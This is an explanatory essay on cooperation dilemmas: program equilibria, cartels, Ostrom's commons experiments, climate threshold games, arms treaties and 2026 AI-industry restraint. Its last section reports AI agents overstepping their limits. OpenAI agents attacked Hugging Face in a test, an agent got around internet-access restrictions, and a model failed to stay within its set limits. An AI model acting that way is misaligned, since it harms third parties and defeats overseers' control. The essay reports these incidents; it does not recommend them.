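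Suppose the program holds back without looking 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When it faces another program of the same kind, one of the nested simulations eventually holds back without looking, after about ten runs on average, and all the others copy it. A program that always harms gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.4, so its owner would have done better with a cooperative one. With three players, though, each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, so the simulations would multiply, which Cooper and colleagues compare to a hydra.

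All of these programs require each player to see the code that will actually run and to be sure that the other can't replace it afterwards. Cooper and colleagues suggest the model could also describe institutions that are transparent to each other. Some laws and constitutions are a little like this, because foreigners can read them and governments can't change them overnight. But war plans are usually secret, and a general can depart from them. Programs that can read each other can also lock in bad outcomes. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for a single play of the game, which means that any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone.

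### When agreement is the danger

Rivals who agree to stop competing may do so at somebody else's expense. Suppose the two firms in Osborne's price war set their prices every month and agree to keep them high, so their customers pay more. A firm that breaks the deal gains $200 once, but then loses $400 a month because its rival also cuts prices. The deal can last if *δ* is at least one third, a lower threshold than in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

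Competition law therefore tries to keep firms in the prisoner's dilemma. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing contract, and in many countries the first member of a cartel to confess can escape a fine. Openness, which helps countries keep an arms treaty, also helps a cartel catch members who cut prices. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged for concrete, hoping buyers would shop around. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year, and economists who studied the case thought the published prices had helped the firms stop undercutting each other.

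States can collude too. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, which had been enemies, signed a pact that secretly divided Poland between them. Both invaded Poland within weeks, and the pact spared them a fight with each other for almost two years.

An enforcer strong enough to make every rival keep its promises could also exploit them. Suppose it raises two players' payoffs from 1 to 3 each and charges each of them a fee. Both are better off if the fee is below 2. But once they have disarmed, nothing stops the enforcer from charging more than it promised, which is the problem Acemoglu described.

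Suppose unrestrained competition would leave each player with 1, an honest enforcer would give each 3, and a tyrant would leave each with −7. Appointing an enforcer is then worth the risk only if the chance of tyranny is below 20 per cent. Dividing the enforcer's powers among several bodies may lower that chance, but those bodies then have to agree before they can punish anyone. If competition would instead leave each player with −5, they would do better on average with an enforcer if the chance of tyranny was below 80 per cent. They might still regret appointing one, since rivals who are free to compete can try to negotiate again next year, and a tyrant may not let them.

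## What happens when people try to escape these situations?

Groups sometimes restrain themselves without appointing anyone powerful enough to become a tyrant. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who share a resource that each is tempted to overuse, such as a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments on whether such groups can hold back by talking, punishing each other, or both.

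### Talking and punishing

In each round, eight subjects divided tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one, in which every extra token lowered the return on all the others. The figures fit a simple formula. If the group puts *X* tokens into the shared investment, it earns

18*X* − *X*²/4

more than it would have earned privately. This is highest, at 324, when *X* is 36. But suppose a subject owns 4 of those 36 tokens. By adding a fifth she gains 7.75, while the other seven lose 8 between them. In equilibrium the total reaches 64, and the group earns only 128, just under 40 per cent of what it could have had.

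Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, reports how much of the possible gain groups got when each member had 25 tokens a round:

| | Before the cost of punishment | After it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No talking or punishment | 21% | 21% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Punishment only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion, with punishment imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
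| A discussion, with punishment the group had voted for | 93% | 90% |

Nobody enforced the promises that subjects made in these discussions, and each subject then chose anonymously, so in theory the talk should have changed nothing. When an experimenter just announced the total that was best for the group, the effect lasted only one round, so discussion did more than give people that information. Ostrom thinks it also let subjects make an agreement, come to trust each other and scold the group when somebody cheated.

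Promises were harder to keep when cheats could take more. Groups that talked before every round got 99 per cent of the possible gain when each person had 10 tokens, but 73 per cent when each had 25. Ostrom compares the two versions to farmers cutting trees in a shared forest with handsaws and with chainsaws.

It is less clear that punishment helps. Subjects could pay a fee to fine one another, and when they couldn't talk to each other, they did this so often that the group ended up poorer than if nobody had been able to punish. Some seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. The 90 per cent in the last row comes only from groups that voted for punishment, and these groups may have been more cooperative to begin with. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports another experiment on a shared resource, in which talking improved results but punishment didn't,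 whether or not subjects could talk.

### Avoiding a disaster together

In those experiments, overuse reduced everyone's income gradually. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave groups of six students a target and a penalty for missing it. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. They kept whatever they had left if the fund reached €120, and otherwise risked losing all of it.

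A fair share was €20, which left a student with €20 if the group succeeded. The next table compares this with what a student could expect to keep by giving nothing in a group that failed:

| Chance of losing everything after a failure | Kept by giving a fair share if the group succeeds | Expected by giving nothing if it fails | Groups that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
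| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Even when success was worth five times as much as failure, half the groups missed the target, most of them narrowly. A student who gave less could hope that someone else would make up the difference.

These groups couldn't discuss a plan, but the 400 students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) could propose a group target and pledge a contribution before choosing how much to contribute. They played in groups of ten, and each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Each chip contributed paid every group member 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15.

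When the threshold is known, this is an assurance game. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 to contribute her own 15 and avoid losing €15.

In other groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips and was set by spinning a wheel after everyone had contributed. Each chip beyond the first hundred then lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. With the extra 5 cents, an expensive chip was worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. Since the chip cost €1, buying it benefited the group but lost the buyer 80 cents, so the players were back in a prisoner's dilemma.

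Groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster 18 times out of 20, while groups that didn't know it never did. The uninformed groups proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips, and pledged more than 150 in total, but contributed only about 80. In the groups that knew the threshold, 98 per cent of players gave at least what they had pledged, and one person caused each of the two failures by giving far less.

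Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no such difference. When the threshold was known and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. So fear of a disaster can get a group to cooperate when its members know exactly what will prevent it, even if they don't know how bad it would be.

Uncertainty about the threshold stops mattering only when it is very small. In a later experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, no group avoided disaster when groups knew only that the threshold was between 140 and 160, and four in ten did when the range was 145 to 155. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested warnings in a ten-round game. Groups at first knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. A warning after five rounds that narrowed the range to between $108 and $132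 led to more cooperation, though it didn't reliably prevent disaster. A vaguer warning, of between $84 and $156, was less useful.

### Falling behind in a race

In a race, players also have to watch how far ahead their rival is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of volunteers acted as companies developing a technology. In total, 340 people finished it. In each round, a player moved forward one step by choosing Safe or one and a half by choosing Unsafe, which also earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points but might suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe,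 multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe average 61 points each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. Mutual restraint is much better in the two riskier versions, but it is easily broken because a single Unsafe round beats a rival who always chooses Safe. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a player who chooses Unsafe in just one of the nine rounds has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and averages about 99 points.

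Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions before collecting their data, but the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices.

The findings about rivals came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. The strongest finding was that players followed their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were nearly twice as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe.

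The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis and about a quarter in another. Only the first result was statistically significant, and only just (*p* = 0.048, where 0.05 is the usual limit). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the relation disappeared or slightly reversed.

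The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if an accident could ruin both companies, as it can in most models of an AI race.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players was a better predictor.

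The effect of falling behind could also depend on the prompt. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 per cent of rounds when last and 20 per cent when leading. When told to play an executive near the bold end of a risk-attitude scale, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

A model can also make sensible-looking moves without understanding how they affect the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules of the race correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time. All these results are exploratory and apply to particular models and prompts.

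### Canals, pastures and cod

Outside the laboratory, people can spend years adjusting their rules. In 1998, Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by the government, allowing for differences such as size and terrain. The farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more food, although many of the government's systems had more modern engineering. Ostrom attributes this to the farmers' ability to talk to each other, make their own rules and punish people who break them.

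In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom compared shared resources that people had managed for generations with others that had failed. She found eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to have, which she called design principles:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take is in proportion to what they contribute.
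- Most users can help to change the rules.
- The people who monitor the resource are users or answer to them.
- Punishments start small and grow with repeated offences.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- The government lets users make their own rules.
- In large systems, small groups handle local matters and larger ones handle the rest.

One of her examples is Törbel, a Swiss village that in 1517 barred owners from sending more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could count the cows in a barn, and the official who fined offenders kept half the fines. At Alanya, in Turkey, fishermen who had been fighting over the best places drew lots for them each year and moved along one place each day. If somebody stole a good place, the man whose turn it was would notice at once.

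A group will change its rules only if enough members expect the benefits to outweigh the effort and expense of agreeing on new rules, getting used to them and monitoring them. If a majority can decide, it may adopt rules that benefit itself and harm the rest. Some arrangements save a pasture by keeping poorer neighbours off it.

The cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed even though a single government had the power to protect most of it. Foreign fleets had taken huge catches in the 1960s, and in 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 miles of its coast. Canadian boats then replaced many of the foreign ones. Scientists estimated the number of fish partly from trawlers' hourly catch, which stayed high as the cod disappeared because crews had better equipment and the remaining fish gathered in dense shoals. When scientists realised that they had overestimated the stock, they recommended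 cutting the 1989 catch to 125,000 tonnes, but the fisheries minister allowed 235,000.

In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their work. It did not allow commercial fishing again until 2024, and then only a small catch of 18,000 tonnes. Fishermen, plant workers and the towns they lived in all ended up worse off. Barrett and Dannenberg give fisheries as an example of an uncertain threshold, because many species crash below some minimum population, and nobody knows what that minimum is.

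### Treaties on ozone and weapons

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful environmental treaty. It limited CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Later amendments phased them out almost completely. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this largely to a rule that members must restrict trade in these products with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country saves 10 by staying out, but loses 3 in trade for each of its five main partners that joins. If three have joined, it loses 9 and still gains by staying out. If four have, it loses 12 and does better to join. The rule turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. So that the first countries to ratify would not be bound alone, the treaty came into force only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's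 consumption, had ratified it.

Ozone depletion was also easier to solve than most such problems. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the country benefits worth dozens of times the cost even if no other country did the same, so the largest producer had a reason to act alone. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018, researchers measuring the air noticed new emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

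Weapons treaties have no such fund and usually no trade penalty, but some have lasted. During the War of 1812, Britain and the United States raced to build warships on Lake Ontario. By 1814 the British had a ship there with more guns than Nelson's *Victory*. In 1817 the two governments agreed to keep one small warship each on Lake Ontario and two each on the lakes above it. Either could leave with six months' notice. The United States gave notice in 1864, during its civil war, but withdrew it the next year. The agreement is still in force, with some changes.

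The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended a much larger race. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy scrapped battleships and agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years. Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the British or American one. The American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept because American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's instructions. The treaty saved all five countries a great deal of money for a while, although they competed in cruisers instead. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended in 1936.

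New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, outlasted good relations between the two countries. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, and both sides had met the limits by 2018. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding replacement. President Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but neither side could inspect the other to check compliance.

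### What separates success from failure?

The arrangements that lasted made cheating easy to notice before the cheater could benefit. Neighbours could count each other's cows, and a large warship took months to build in plain view. As in repeated games, the faster a rival can respond, the less anyone gains by cheating. In the cod fishery, by contrast, people couldn't see how much they were taking from the stock until most of it was gone.

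But Japan left the naval treaty even though its leaders could see how many battleships the others had, because they wanted more themselves. An agreement lasts only while each member expects to do better inside it than outside, and that can change when a new government comes to power or one member grows stronger. The Montreal Protocol made leaving expensive and paid some countries to stay.

The timing of losses and benefits also matters. A smaller cod catch in 1989 would have hurt fishing towns that year, while the benefit was uncertain and years away. CFC producers, by contrast, could switch to other products and keep making money.

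A few famous cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because a case like the Montreal Protocol had nearly all of them at once. Experiments can change one condition at a time, and in them discussion and a precisely known threshold both made a large difference. But the subjects were risking a few euros for about an hour, and none had to answer to voters or shareholders.

### The AI companies' attempts in 2026

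AI companies also tried to restrain themselves in 2026, though few of their steps changed what a company would gain by racing. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, but it dropped that pledge in February. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

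Anthropic's old promise to pause applied whatever its rivals did, so the company could have lost its place in the race by keeping it. The new promise applies only when Anthropic would give up fairly little by pausing. If every company adopted the new promise, at most the leader would ever have to pause, and in a close race no company would.

Several companies did stop some of their work later in the year, after things went wrong. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its "Path to Astra" (September 2026). Anthropic reported in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

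On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and the company then paused training of its most capable models, according to "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it, according to "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026).

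These pauses delayed the companies, so they were more than statements. But each company was responding to faults in its own systems, which might have hurt it whatever its rivals did. The pauses don't show that any company would slow down to reduce a shared risk, and none of them required a rival to slow down too.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to a joint slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these. In response, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also let evaluators in, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" (ANI, "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development", September 2026).

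Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns", September 2026).

Evaluators could eventually change the companies' incentives by telling the others when one was speeding up, so that a company that cheated would gain less time. But evaluators alone don't slow anyone down. Coordinating the pace would, but no company can do that alone. Public support from Altman and Musk helps if the companies are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it expected the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so it could sincerely want a joint slowdown and still race.

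A joint slowdown might also be illegal, because rivals who agree to release products more slowly resemble a cartel, and a good motive may be no defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a reason for rivals to stop competing. A government can avoid the problem by setting the limit itself or by passing a law that permits the agreement. Each company can also let evaluators in separately, without agreeing with its rivals on how fast to go.

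Companies near the front may also want a slowdown to protect their position. Five days before Amodei's essay, "Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3" (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) ranked the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI joint first. A rule that froze everyone's progress would suit both companies. This motive explains Altman's support better than Musk's, since xAI wasn't in the lead.

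But the proposal could still be a good one despite the companies' self-interest, since a slowdown that suits them could also make everyone else safer. Better tests of a rule are whether it would bind the company that proposed it, and whether customers and smaller rivals would lose more from it than the public would gain in safety.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board ("Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", Associated Press, September 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court, and as Gan noted, it doesn't limit anyone's speed. Audits may produce useful information, but a company that signs and keeps racing loses nothing except perhaps some reputation. Earlier that month, OpenAI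 had called for mandatory national rules. With large enough penalties, such rules would reduce the benefit of racing, at least for companies within reach of American law.

Chinese companies would still be free to race. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next due by November ("U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions", Axios, September 2026). The channel might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either side to slow down. A treaty that did would be harder to check than the one on the Great Lakes, because although a large data centre is easy to see from above, it is hard to tell from outside whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
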